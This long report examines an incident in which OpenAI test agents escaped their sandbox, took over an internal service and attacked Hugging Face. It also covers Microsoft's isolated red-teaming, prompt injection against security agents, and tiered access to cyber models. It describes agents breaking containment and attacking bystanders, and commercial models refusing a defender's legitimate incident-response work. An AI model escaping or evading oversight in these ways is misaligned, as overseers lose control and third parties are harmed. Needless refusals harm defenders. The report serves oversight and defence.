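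California followed with a lawsuit on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safety practices. It seeks court-ordered changes, penalties of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of any resulting profits. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). By 7 July OpenAI had seen agents escape onto the internet, communicate without permission and take over an internal service, so it had good reason to expect another attempt, although it could not have foreseen the exact flaws.

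OpenAI told the Associated Press that California appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) offers some support for this, reporting Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude model reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. That makes OpenAI's failure less unusual, though it doesn't excuse the decision to keep testing after the June alert.

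On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it asked both companies for information and is assessing their replies.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Act exempts research and that some lawyers doubt it covers what happened. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption looks easier to apply to OpenAI's prototype than to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a commercial product.

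## Did Microsoft test its model more safely?

Microsoft probably tested its model more safely, but it had an easier job because its model was much weaker and had its safety training in place. Microsoft reports that its benchmark tests had no connection to the outside world, whereas OpenAI had left its agents one indirect route to the internet. Microsoft's claim covers only part of its testing, and no outsider has publicly confirmed it.

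### Microsoft's four-part assessment

After MAI-Cyber-1-Flash was trained, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, assessed it in four ways. Microsoft summarises the work in the model card.

The team began with benchmarks for early signs of dangerous abilities, such as writing malware, finding vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, developing complete exploits and planning long tasks. Microsoft says the test environment for this part of the assessment had no access to production systems, the public internet or external services. It also says it strictly controlled the model's tools, the code the model ran and the movement of data.

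Next, Microsoft built an autonomous system to attack the model's safeguards, using PyRIT, its own framework for such tests. The system drew on more than a million multi-turn jailbreak conversations, in which a user tries over several messages to get a model to drop its restrictions. Those conversations were source material, so their number isn't a count of the attacks Microsoft ran on this model. Microsoft doesn't report how many attacks succeeded.

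Microsoft's security experts also tested the model by hand. They used it in workflows that resembled real security work, with people involved throughout, and examined whether its separate outputs could be combined into a more serious attack. This test is useful for a small model, which might fail to write a whole exploit but still supply parts that a skilled person could assemble.

Finally, an independent third party did its own assessment and found no critical-severity problems. Microsoft doesn't name the assessor or explain the severity scale, so there may have been problems one level below critical.

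### What the isolation claim covers

Microsoft writes that "all benchmark testing" took place in the isolated environment, but this statement is part of the red team's account of testing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash by itself, so it may not cover every score in the launch announcement. Microsoft says nothing similar about the MDASH runs, which combined the model with GPT-5.4 and produced the advertised CyberGym score. It is unclear whether the statement covers even the ExploitGym result, because Microsoft lists that result with the performance results and not with the red team's work. The statement also doesn't clearly cover the automated attacks and the expert tests, because they weren't benchmarks.

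Using GPT-5.4 would not necessarily have broken the isolation, because a harness can send text to a model on one server and run the model's commands in an offline sandbox elsewhere. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, so it may have run GPT-5.4 on its own machines. Suleyman and Gallot promise MDASH customers "sandboxed execution environments with no internet access", and it would be odd if Microsoft had used less isolated ones itself. But it hasn't said what environments it used for the MDASH benchmarks, the runs that included the more dangerous model.

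Microsoft also doesn't say whether its test machines shared storage or other internal services with the rest of its network. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that blocking direct internet access "proved insufficient" because agents could reach and exploit shared services. Microsoft's wording is stronger, since it rules out all internet access and not only direct access, but a flaw in a shared internal service could still open a way out.

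### How strong were the models?

Both companies ran ExploitGym, so it offers the most direct comparison. Its 898 tasks come from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). An attempt succeeds only if the agent captures the task's flag and an AI judge finds that the agent used the assigned vulnerability.

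The table combines the results in *ExploitGym* with those that Microsoft reports for its own model.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520 tasks) | V8 (185 tasks) | Linux kernel (193 tasks) | Total solved | Flags captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 36 |
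| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not reported |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. ExploitGym ran each model in a full coding tool, such as OpenAI's Codex, and allowed two hours per task. GPT-5.4 averaged 444 model calls per task. Microsoft used what it calls "a lightweight terminal harness" and doesn't state a time limit. It says its model may do better inside MDASH.

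Isolation may have lowered the Microsoft model's score. The network rules that Willison quotes from the ExploitGym paper let agents download packages and the tools needed to build V8. Without such downloads, Microsoft's model could use only what was already on the machine.

A better harness would probably have helped, but not enough to close the gap with GPT-5.4. GLM-5.1, the predecessor of the model that Hugging Face used to analyse the attack, solved only four tasks with a full coding tool. A score of zero is therefore unsurprising for a model with 5 billion active parameters.

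The models in OpenAI's July test were far stronger than Microsoft's. OpenAI counted 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, which implies that at least one model had produced a correct answer to each of the other 700. The 700 figure isn't comparable with GPT-5.5's 120, because it covers many attempts and OpenAI did not check whether agents had used the assigned vulnerability. Still, OpenAI was trying to contain models with a long record of successful exploits, while Microsoft was containing one that had none on this benchmark.

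The flags column shows why this matters for containment. GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags that didn't count as successes, because it had broken in through a different vulnerability from the one assigned. Usually an agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. Less often, it decided the assigned flaw was unusable and searched for a new way in. A model that does this inside a task is also more likely to find a flaw in the sandbox around it.

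### Safety training and refusals

Microsoft benchmarked MAI-Cyber-1-Flash as released, with its safety training in place, which measures how the product will behave. OpenAI's July test, with reduced refusals and no classifiers, gives a better estimate of the worst case but is more dangerous to run.

Leaving content filters on or off can change a score completely. ExploitGym obtained its main results through programmes that switch off these filters for approved security research. With OpenAI's default filters restored, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tools. Even with the filters off, GPT-5.4 refused 36 times because of its training.

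Some of the zeros for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash could therefore be refusals. Microsoft trained the model not to carry out offensive tasks such as deploying malware, and doesn't report how often the model declined an ExploitGym task.

Refusals probably aren't the whole explanation, though. The same release version scored 0.314 on CVEBench, which tests whether agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications, so it evidently carried out some attacks rather than refusing them. ExploitGym tasks are generally harder because they usually require an agent to work out how a program arranges its memory and then corrupt that memory in a precise way. The CVEBench score also means Microsoft had good reason to isolate the model, despite its failure on ExploitGym.

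Microsoft doesn't say whether it tested a version with its refusals removed. The omission is less serious than it would be for a model that anyone could download and retrain, because MAI-Cyber-1-Flash runs only inside MDASH. But the published scores may still understate what the model could do for someone who defeated its safeguards.

### Does a quiet test prove that isolation works?

Microsoft says the model's outputs stayed inside the test environment, but it doesn't say whether the model ever tried to get out. If it didn't try, the sandbox may have had serious security flaws that the test didn't reveal.

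A test with a weak model can reveal little about whether the test environment is secure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance the environment has a flaw an agent could escape through. If a strong model would find such a flaw half the time, a test with no escape lowers that chance to about 11%. If a weak model would find it only once in a hundred tests, the same result lowers the chance only to 19.8%.

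No model escaped in Microsoft's tests, but that is very weak evidence that the same environment would contain a model like OpenAI's research prototype. The case for Microsoft's precaution depends much more on its design, because an agent can't exploit a package server it can't reach, however capable it is.

The July attack gives this argument some support. According to OpenAI, one agent had already taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox when it tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the agent until it exploited the package service. Without that service, the agent would at least have needed another route, and looking for one would have given OpenAI more time to notice.

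Complete isolation may cause a test to underestimate agents, because they often need to install software. OpenAI accepted more of this risk after the attack, but its new rules still let high-risk tests use a service that holds cached internet content if a workflow needs it. Microsoft's environment, as described, was stricter than both OpenAI's old and new rules.

### What have outsiders checked?

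Amir wrote in July that nobody outside Microsoft had verified that its test environment was isolated. Microsoft's third-party assessment doesn't provide that verification, because Microsoft describes it as an assessment of the model. The assessor looked for risks that the company's own tests had missed, and Microsoft doesn't mention any inspection of the test environment.

OpenAI's outside testing of GPT-5.6 Sol was better documented. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, describes three sets of tests, one of which used current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. METR (2026) also evaluated the model and received a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of its usual safeguards. Although OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, which limits its independence, readers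 know who did the testing and what access they had.

This did not prevent the July attack. METR published its evaluation on 26 June, the day agents in one of OpenAI's tests first gained administrator access to the package service. METR could hardly have noticed this, because it was examining a model, not OpenAI's research network.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and wants companies to host outside evaluators on their premises, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the events of July still support it. The argument applies equally to Microsoft's unnamed assessor, who could have examined the model thoroughly without learning whether the sandbox was secure.

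After the attack, OpenAI brought in outsiders who saw more. They included Wijk and colleagues and the security company CrowdStrike, which helped validate OpenAI's account of what the agents had done in its network. The public knows of CrowdStrike's work mainly from OpenAI.

OpenAI then arranged for more regular scrutiny. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations:

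| Assessor | Main subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a later test of its monitors planned |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and reward hacking |

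These assessments go well beyond testing a finished model. Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months to study training, testing and internal use, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But none of the four projects focuses mainly on isolating test environments. GovAI, an AI policy research group, recommended in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, that such assessments cover monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and alignment. OpenAI's first projects concentrate on alignment and monitoring, with less attention to the security controls, which failed in July.

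Critics also object to the limits on evaluators' access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

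Access to staff matters for failures like OpenAI's misjudged alert in June. Logs can show that an alert went off, but an outsider would need interviews or messages to understand why nobody acted on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Under the terms quoted in the post, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

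Transluce, a non-profit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will take no payment and will have six weeks of access, starting in early December, to several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, but its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found a problem in a model like the July prototype, the committee would learn of it, but under these terms the public would not.

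Microsoft mentions no embedded assessors in its launch post or model card. Its claim may still be true. An offline environment is easier to inspect than an entire research network, and an outside firm could examine the configuration, try to send data out and publish the result without revealing anything about how Microsoft trained the model.

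## What can Microsoft's agents change on customers' systems?

Microsoft designed Project Perception's green agents to change customers' systems, for example by patching laptops or shielding a flaw until a patch can go out. The platform became generally available on 17 November 2026 as Microsoft Perception, but the agent that makes these changes was still in public preview. The generally available agents mostly find weaknesses, rank them and recommend responses.

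Acting on real infrastructure "is the product", as Amir put it in July, so isolated testing can't make these changes safe. Once a customer lets an agent patch 5,000 laptops, safety depends on the agent's permissions, who approves its changes and how easily the customer can undo them.

A bad patch from Codex Security, OpenAI's nearest equivalent, does no harm until a developer accepts it and the company releases the new version. A mistake by one of Microsoft's green agents has to pass through fewer steps before it can break a laptop.

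### One weakness, from discovery to repair

An accountant's work laptop might run an outdated PDF reader and still hold the credentials of an administrator who once signed in to fix a printer. An attacker who exploited the PDF reader could steal those credentials and take over the administrator's account.

A red agent is meant to find this path before an attacker does. In its launch post, Microsoft shows all three teams of agents reading from one shared store of information about the customer. The store combines data on devices, accounts, alerts and known weaknesses from products such as Defender, which detects threats, and Entra ID, which manages sign-ins. It also includes maps of how accounts and machines connect, so the red agent might find the path without touching the laptop.

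It is less clear what the agent does next. Microsoft (2026) wrote in its November release post that red agents also validate the paths they find, and on its product page it describes them as simulating attacks. The page doesn't specify whether an agent would try the stored credentials or only work out that they should open the account. Trying them would be more convincing but would mean using an administrator's account on a live network.

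Someone then has to decide whether the path matters. It matters a great deal if the administrator can reset everyone's password, but hardly at all if the company closed the account last year. At launch, Microsoft assigned this decision to the blue agents. By November, a green agent called the Posture Prioritization Agent was ranking weaknesses of this kind. In a post for IT staff, Microsoft (2026) says the score is based on factors including the likelihood of an attack, the importance of the affected machines and whether an attacker could reach the flaw. The agent explains its ranking and looks for single fixes that reduce several risks, such as updating the PDF reader across the whole company, but it doesn't install the update.

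The blue agents matter when someone already seems to be using the path. One, the Triage Agent, gives a verdict on each alert. Another, the Attack Investigation Agent, examines activity across devices, accounts, email and cloud services, including activity that set off no alert. It reconstructs the attack and recommends a response, such as containing the administrator's account or isolating the laptop. Customers can set both agents to start automatically, so they may have read a lot of company data before an analyst opens the alert.

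The Risk Reduction Agent, which is green, handles the repair. If a new version of the PDF reader exists, the agent coordinates the update through Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing company devices, and the IT department controls the deployment. If the company can't patch immediately, the agent can apply temporary protection and track the flaw until someone fixes it. Microsoft doesn't say whether IT also controls the temporary protection, but applying it would still need approval under the platform's general rule if it counted as a critical action.

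Updating the PDF reader would leave the administrator's credentials on the laptop, so removing them takes a separate change. Green agents can propose or carry out changes of this kind, according to the United Nations University's assessment *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026).

### Who has to approve a change?

Every agent has its own identity and permissions, and Microsoft promises to give each one only the access its task requires (least privilege). Each session records what the agents did, what they recommended and what people approved. A user can read an agent's reasoning, reject its recommendation, suggest another or stop the session. On its product page, Microsoft also promises to log every action and to ask for approval before "critical actions".

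Microsoft's agents may not need approval for every high-impact action. According to UNU's summary of the documentation, such actions "can require" approval, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026) told customers they would need to establish which ones do. Part of the answer to Amir therefore depends on each customer's settings.

Impact is also hard to define in advance. Isolating the accountant's laptop is a nuisance on most days, but on payday it could delay everyone's wages. A rule based on the type of action would treat the two cases alike, and one based on consequences would work only if the agent had the payroll date.

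The person who approves a fix may not work for the customer. Many companies pay an outside firm to handle their security, and Scott Woodgate, a Microsoft Security general manager, says in *Microsoft's Project Perception Gives Partners New Security AI Tools* (Millward, 2026) that such firms now have the tools to carry fixes through "end to end". An outside analyst could judge an attack better than the customer's own staff but not know which old program the warehouse depends on.

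*Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements that teams building agents on Microsoft's cloud all call human approval. In the first, a message requests permission, but no software is waiting for the reply. In the second, the program that calls the agent fills in a field marking the request as approved. Only the third suspends the agent until an identified person decides. Bertram was writing about Microsoft Foundry, a separate service for building agents. UNU describes approval in Perception as coming before execution, which sounds like the third arrangement. A customer could check this by leaving a request unanswered and seeing whether anything changes.

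### What shipped between July and November

Directions on Microsoft (2026), which covers the company for its customers, reported on launch day that Microsoft officials had given no specifics about the "actuators" that turn an agent's decision into an action. The demonstrations were more modest than the launch language. According to Forrester's *Microsoft's Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right*, green agents drafted fixes for web applications and opened pull requests on GitHub, which a developer could then accept or reject.

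The preview began on 3 August and let customers try the agents on their own systems. Millward had earlier described it as private, but Microsoft called it public, as did TechRepublic on 4 August.

In November, *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) listed four blue agents and the Recon Agent as generally available, with integrations and vulnerability shielding still in preview. Microsoft's post for IT staff also lists the Posture Prioritization Agent as generally available.

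| Part of the platform | What it does to a customer's systems | Status in mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Recon Agent | Looks for weaknesses | Generally available |
| Four blue agents | Investigate threats and recommend responses | Generally available |
| Posture Prioritization Agent (green) | Ranks weaknesses | Generally available |
| Risk Reduction Agent (green) | Coordinates patches and applies temporary shields | Public preview |

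Amir's statement that green agents change live systems "as their normal function" therefore fits only one of these two green agents, since the other produces a ranked list. Microsoft's product page has the same ambiguity. The overview describes green agents that "remediate and harden", while the answers to common questions describe agents that "recommend actions".

The preview label means that Microsoft considers the feature unfinished, but a customer who turns it on still gets patches applied to their machines. Some finished parts can also do more than give advice. Microsoft's product page gives containing a threat as an example of what agents can do through actuators.

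### The October controls

On 19 October Microsoft announced tools for restraining AI agents. In *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, Abdo (2026) compares agents to employees who already have access to a company's systems. The tools assess each agent's risk and can shut it down, block it from making changes or require a person to step in, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*.

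EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) explains how the parts fit together. Suppose an employee has an agent that processes invoices:

- Dynamic Permissions limits the agent to the access it needs for that job and for as long as the job takes. It can never have more authority than the employee has.
- Dynamic Agent Risk keeps reassessing it. If the agent opens an invoice containing hidden instructions and starts looking through salary records, its risk should rise.
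- Dynamic Conditional Access responds to the assessment. It could let the agent keep reading invoices but stop it from changing payments, or make it ask a person first.

At the highest risk levels, the company can isolate or stop the agent. Microsoft also described Guardian Agents, which supervise other agents, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Extends Security Oversight to Workplace AI Agents* (2026).

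Taking away an agent's write access during a task is useful because, with only an off switch, a security team has to either let a suspicious agent continue or leave the job unfinished. But the assessment of the agent has to be accurate and fast enough to prevent damage. An agent that needs two seconds to delete a folder may finish before its score changes.

These tools only partly answer Amir. EconoTimes describes them as controls on workplace agents, such as GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and doesn't report that they also restrain Perception's own green agents. On the day of the general release, *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) still described one of the tools, Dynamic Permissions, as a preview.

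### How approval can fail

Microsoft relies mainly on people to approve important changes. David Weston told Axios that Microsoft has to "earn the right" to more autonomy, and expected customers to build trust gradually before giving the agents more independence. On its product page, Microsoft advises customers to start with low-risk uses and expand automation "as confidence grows".

This is sensible advice, but it makes some of the approval requirements temporary. Amir's objection will become more serious as customers relax the rules, and they have a strong reason to do so. In its release post, Microsoft compares a phishing campaign that took about fourteen days a year earlier with similar recent activity that took 85 minutes and spread from 10 targeted users to 3,000. An analyst who needs an hour to approve a response would use up most of those 85 minutes.

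A person can carefully approve a fix that turns out to be faulty. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and no AI agent was involved. Someone reading a description of that update would have had little chance of spotting the defect, but installing it on a few machines first would probably have revealed it. The IT department's control over deployment may therefore be a better safeguard than the approval, since IT can update ten laptops and wait a day before updating the other 4,990.

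Several agents working in sequence can also make a mistake look well supported. *Research Briefing*, by iamawatchman, quotes Forrester's warning that agents may take different paths and give different answers each time, and adds that one early error can spread through later decisions. In the laptop example, an outdated record might show the administrator's account as active after the company had closed it. The red agent would report a path, the path would be ranked as urgent, and the green agent would propose a repair. All three steps would rely on the same wrong record, so their agreement would give the reviewer very little evidence that the path was real.

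UNU asked in August how customers could reverse an incorrect action. Reconnecting an isolated laptop should be easy, but restoring a program after a patch has altered its data may not be.

Microsoft has warned that attackers can plant instructions in the descriptions of tools that agents use, according to TechRepublic. These tools connect through MCP, a common standard for linking AI models to other software. An agent that follows the planted instructions may disclose data or take an unintended action while making requests that look legitimate.

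This is a particular concern for Perception because its agents read material that attackers produce. The Attack Investigation Agent reads email, and a phishing message could include text written for the agent as well as for the employee. An attacker might try to make the agent dismiss the attack or recommend containing the account of the analyst who had noticed it. Agents can be easy to sway, as when the word "GO" from another agent was enough to sway one of OpenAI's in the July attack.

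Least privilege limits what a misled agent can do, and approval helps if the reviewer looks at the original evidence. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary may be misled too.

An agent can also cause harm without anyone deceiving it. In an article on the main risks of agents, Microsoft acknowledges that an agent "working as designed" can still take steps a person would be unlikely to approve, because its permissions were too broad or its limits unclear.

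People who approve many correct recommendations may stop reading them closely, a problem usually called automation bias. The newsletter raises this danger but offers no data on Perception's users. OpenAI's security staff misjudged an alert on 27 June, which is better evidence that human judgement can fail even with the right information. The parallel is loose because the staff weren't approving an agent's request, but their job was to step in.

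Reviewing every change could be too much work to do carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agents propose 200 changes a day and two of them are harmful. At five minutes each, checking them all would take almost 17 hours, more than two people's working day. If careful reviewers catch 90% of the harmful changes, one gets through every five days on average, but if hurried reviewers catch only half, one gets through every day. A customer could reduce the workload by letting the agents make small changes without approval, but only if it could reliably tell which changes were small.

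### Evidence from use

UNU observed in August that the preview was only days old, so Microsoft had not yet published a record of how the controls behave when an agent is wrong or misled. UNU treated approval workflows and logs as a foundation whose strength customers still had to test.

By November, Microsoft said the Triage Agent could handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. That figure counts every alert the agent can give a verdict on, whether or not the verdict is correct. Microsoft also quoted Karsten Bode, a security architect at the testing company TÜV SÜD, who said the agent's analyses helped staff make faster and more effective decisions. His account is encouraging for triage, but it comes from a customer Microsoft chose to quote, and it concerns an agent that gives advice.

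The green agents would need a different kind of test. TechRepublic suggests measuring how many recommendations need correction, and UNU suggests trying the approval process during a realistic incident and practising how to undo a change. A customer could also plant a false record or a misleading email and see whether the agents and the people supervising them noticed. For Amir's question, the most useful results would be how often customers had to reverse a green agent's change and how long their systems were down in the meantime.

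## Who can use the cyber models, and can a defender get help in an emergency?

OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve their specialised cyber models for customers they have approved beforehand. A company that first applies during an attack may therefore have to manage without them. It can hire a security firm that already has access or run an open-weight model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did in July.

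### How Hugging Face came to use a Chinese model

Hugging Face had a log of the agents' actions and needed to know which credentials the agents had touched, which damage was real and which actions were decoys. This analysis would usually take days, and Hugging Face wanted AI agents to do it in hours.

Hugging Face first sent the material to leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company said this was because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

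Hugging Face did not name the models that refused to help it investigate the attack, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic. If that is right, the attack came from OpenAI's models but the refusals came from Anthropic's, so OpenAI's later decision to admit Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber would not have addressed those refusals.

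The security team switched to GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in mid-June. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, where no provider could block a request or suspend an account. Clément Delangue told Forlini that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". He has an interest in this argument because his business depends on open models, but the refusals were a real obstacle.

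Running the model in-house also avoided giving an outside provider another copy of the stolen credentials referred to in the log. That would be a reason to use a local model even if every commercial provider dropped its safeguards.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. This is good advice for a company with suitable hardware. Under the post, one reader asked whether a small firm without a large AI server could do anything useful. Another replied that four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's desktop AI computers, would be enough, but gave no test results.

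### OpenAI's rollout before the attack

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the company decided to check the person as well as the request. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and a limited set of organisations could get more permissive models.

The first specialised model in the programme, GPT-5.4-Cyber, followed on 14 April. It can examine a compiled program for flaws or malware without the source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to the wider programme. But only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers would get the new model at first. OpenAI wrote that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to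 defend themselves", and that it wanted to rely on objective checks and automate them over time.

OpenAI still decides what the checks are. Two days later, its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organisations to sign up, most of them large banks, technology companies and security firms. Smaller teams could apply for a share of $10 million in credits to use OpenAI's models.

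OpenAI's programme had three levels of access by 7 May, when the company released GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards. Verified defenders could use it with fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware and checking patches. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for a smaller group that also needed to attack systems with the owner's permission.

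OpenAI illustrated the difference with a request to try an exploit on a live server. GPT-5.5 declined, even with the settings for verified defenders, and offered a safer way to check whether the server was vulnerable. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program that would attempt the attack and record the result. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less, and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The company said its safeguards would still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

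When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, it limited the preview to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request and shared the partners' names with officials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*. OpenAI described this as a short-term step and planned a wider release within weeks.

### How access changed after July

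OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to the programme by 21 July, and it encouraged other defenders to apply. On 10 August it introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests. OpenAI recommends this tier for most defensive work, including incident response. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for developing exploits and testing systems with permission.

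The new specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, answered 95% of the requests in an internal OpenAI test of advanced tasks, such as chaining exploits or getting past a login. GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards and 2% with Blue access.

Blue made almost no difference in this test because GPT-5.6 Sol's own training still led it to refuse. Blue may still be useful in an emergency, since someone investigating an attack mostly needs a model to read malicious code rather than write a new chain of exploits. OpenAI also does not list log analysis among the tasks it tested.

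One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a Mac tool that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts Chrome cookies. Of the models shown, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. The request doesn't show who owns the Mac, so at this level of access OpenAI relies heavily on having approved the right people.

OpenAI checks applicants' identities, restricts what they may use the models for, monitors their activity and requires legal attestations. Since 1 September, individual users have also needed a physical security key, which makes an approved account harder to steal. Organisations go through an eligibility review and then enable the models for particular projects, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. These precautions are reasonable, but a company may struggle to complete the checks during an attack, especially at a weekend, which is when the agents spread through Hugging Face's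 systems. OpenAI's August announcement gives no approval time.

A company without OpenAI's approval can now get help from an approved security firm, which may use OpenAI's models for its own customers, including during incidents (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). These firms include Accenture, CrowdStrike and NCC Group. The customer never gets direct access to the model, so it doesn't have to pass OpenAI's checks. This is probably the most useful change for emergencies since July, although the customer still has to find and pay an available firm.

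After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI also offered the affected states and utilities technical help, Daybreak access and up to $1 million in credits, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The announcement, dated 3 September, does not report how soon the help arrived. In it, OpenAI also committed $1 billion in subsidised access and other support, mainly for defenders with small budgets, such as water utilities and community banks. By then, it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces.

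### Tighter rules for stronger models

While OpenAI admitted more defenders, it became more cautious with its newest models. It judged that Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work with the model to a small group of testers and promised to expand access through Blue later. It also warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate defensive work.

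GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI announced on 5 November, has even stricter rules, and approval for Red isn't enough to use it. OpenAI released it first to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands, according to Shao (2026), *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

A help page from OpenAI that covers models up to GPT-6.2 Astra sets out the current rules:

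| Models | Ordinary customers | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception for some users in workspaces approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
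| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Blue, the tier OpenAI recommends for most defenders, therefore does not by itself reduce refusals on the strongest general models. A Blue customer whose request Astra refuses can go back to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol is probably good enough for reading an attack log, since GLM-5.2 managed it, but it may not be enough for a defender who has to understand an exploit that a much stronger model wrote.

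GPT-5.6 Sol has its own drawback, because it was one of the models in the July attack. OpenAI later gave it the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment, without the safeguards in the company's products. It tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Blue removes only some of those safeguards, so the 56% figure doesn't predict how the model would behave for a customer. Still, OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to keep the models away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, a step that a security team in a hurry could easily skip.

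OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set, so it may be less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack a bystander on its own initiative. But it would be more useful to a criminal who got hold of an approved account.

### Microsoft's rules

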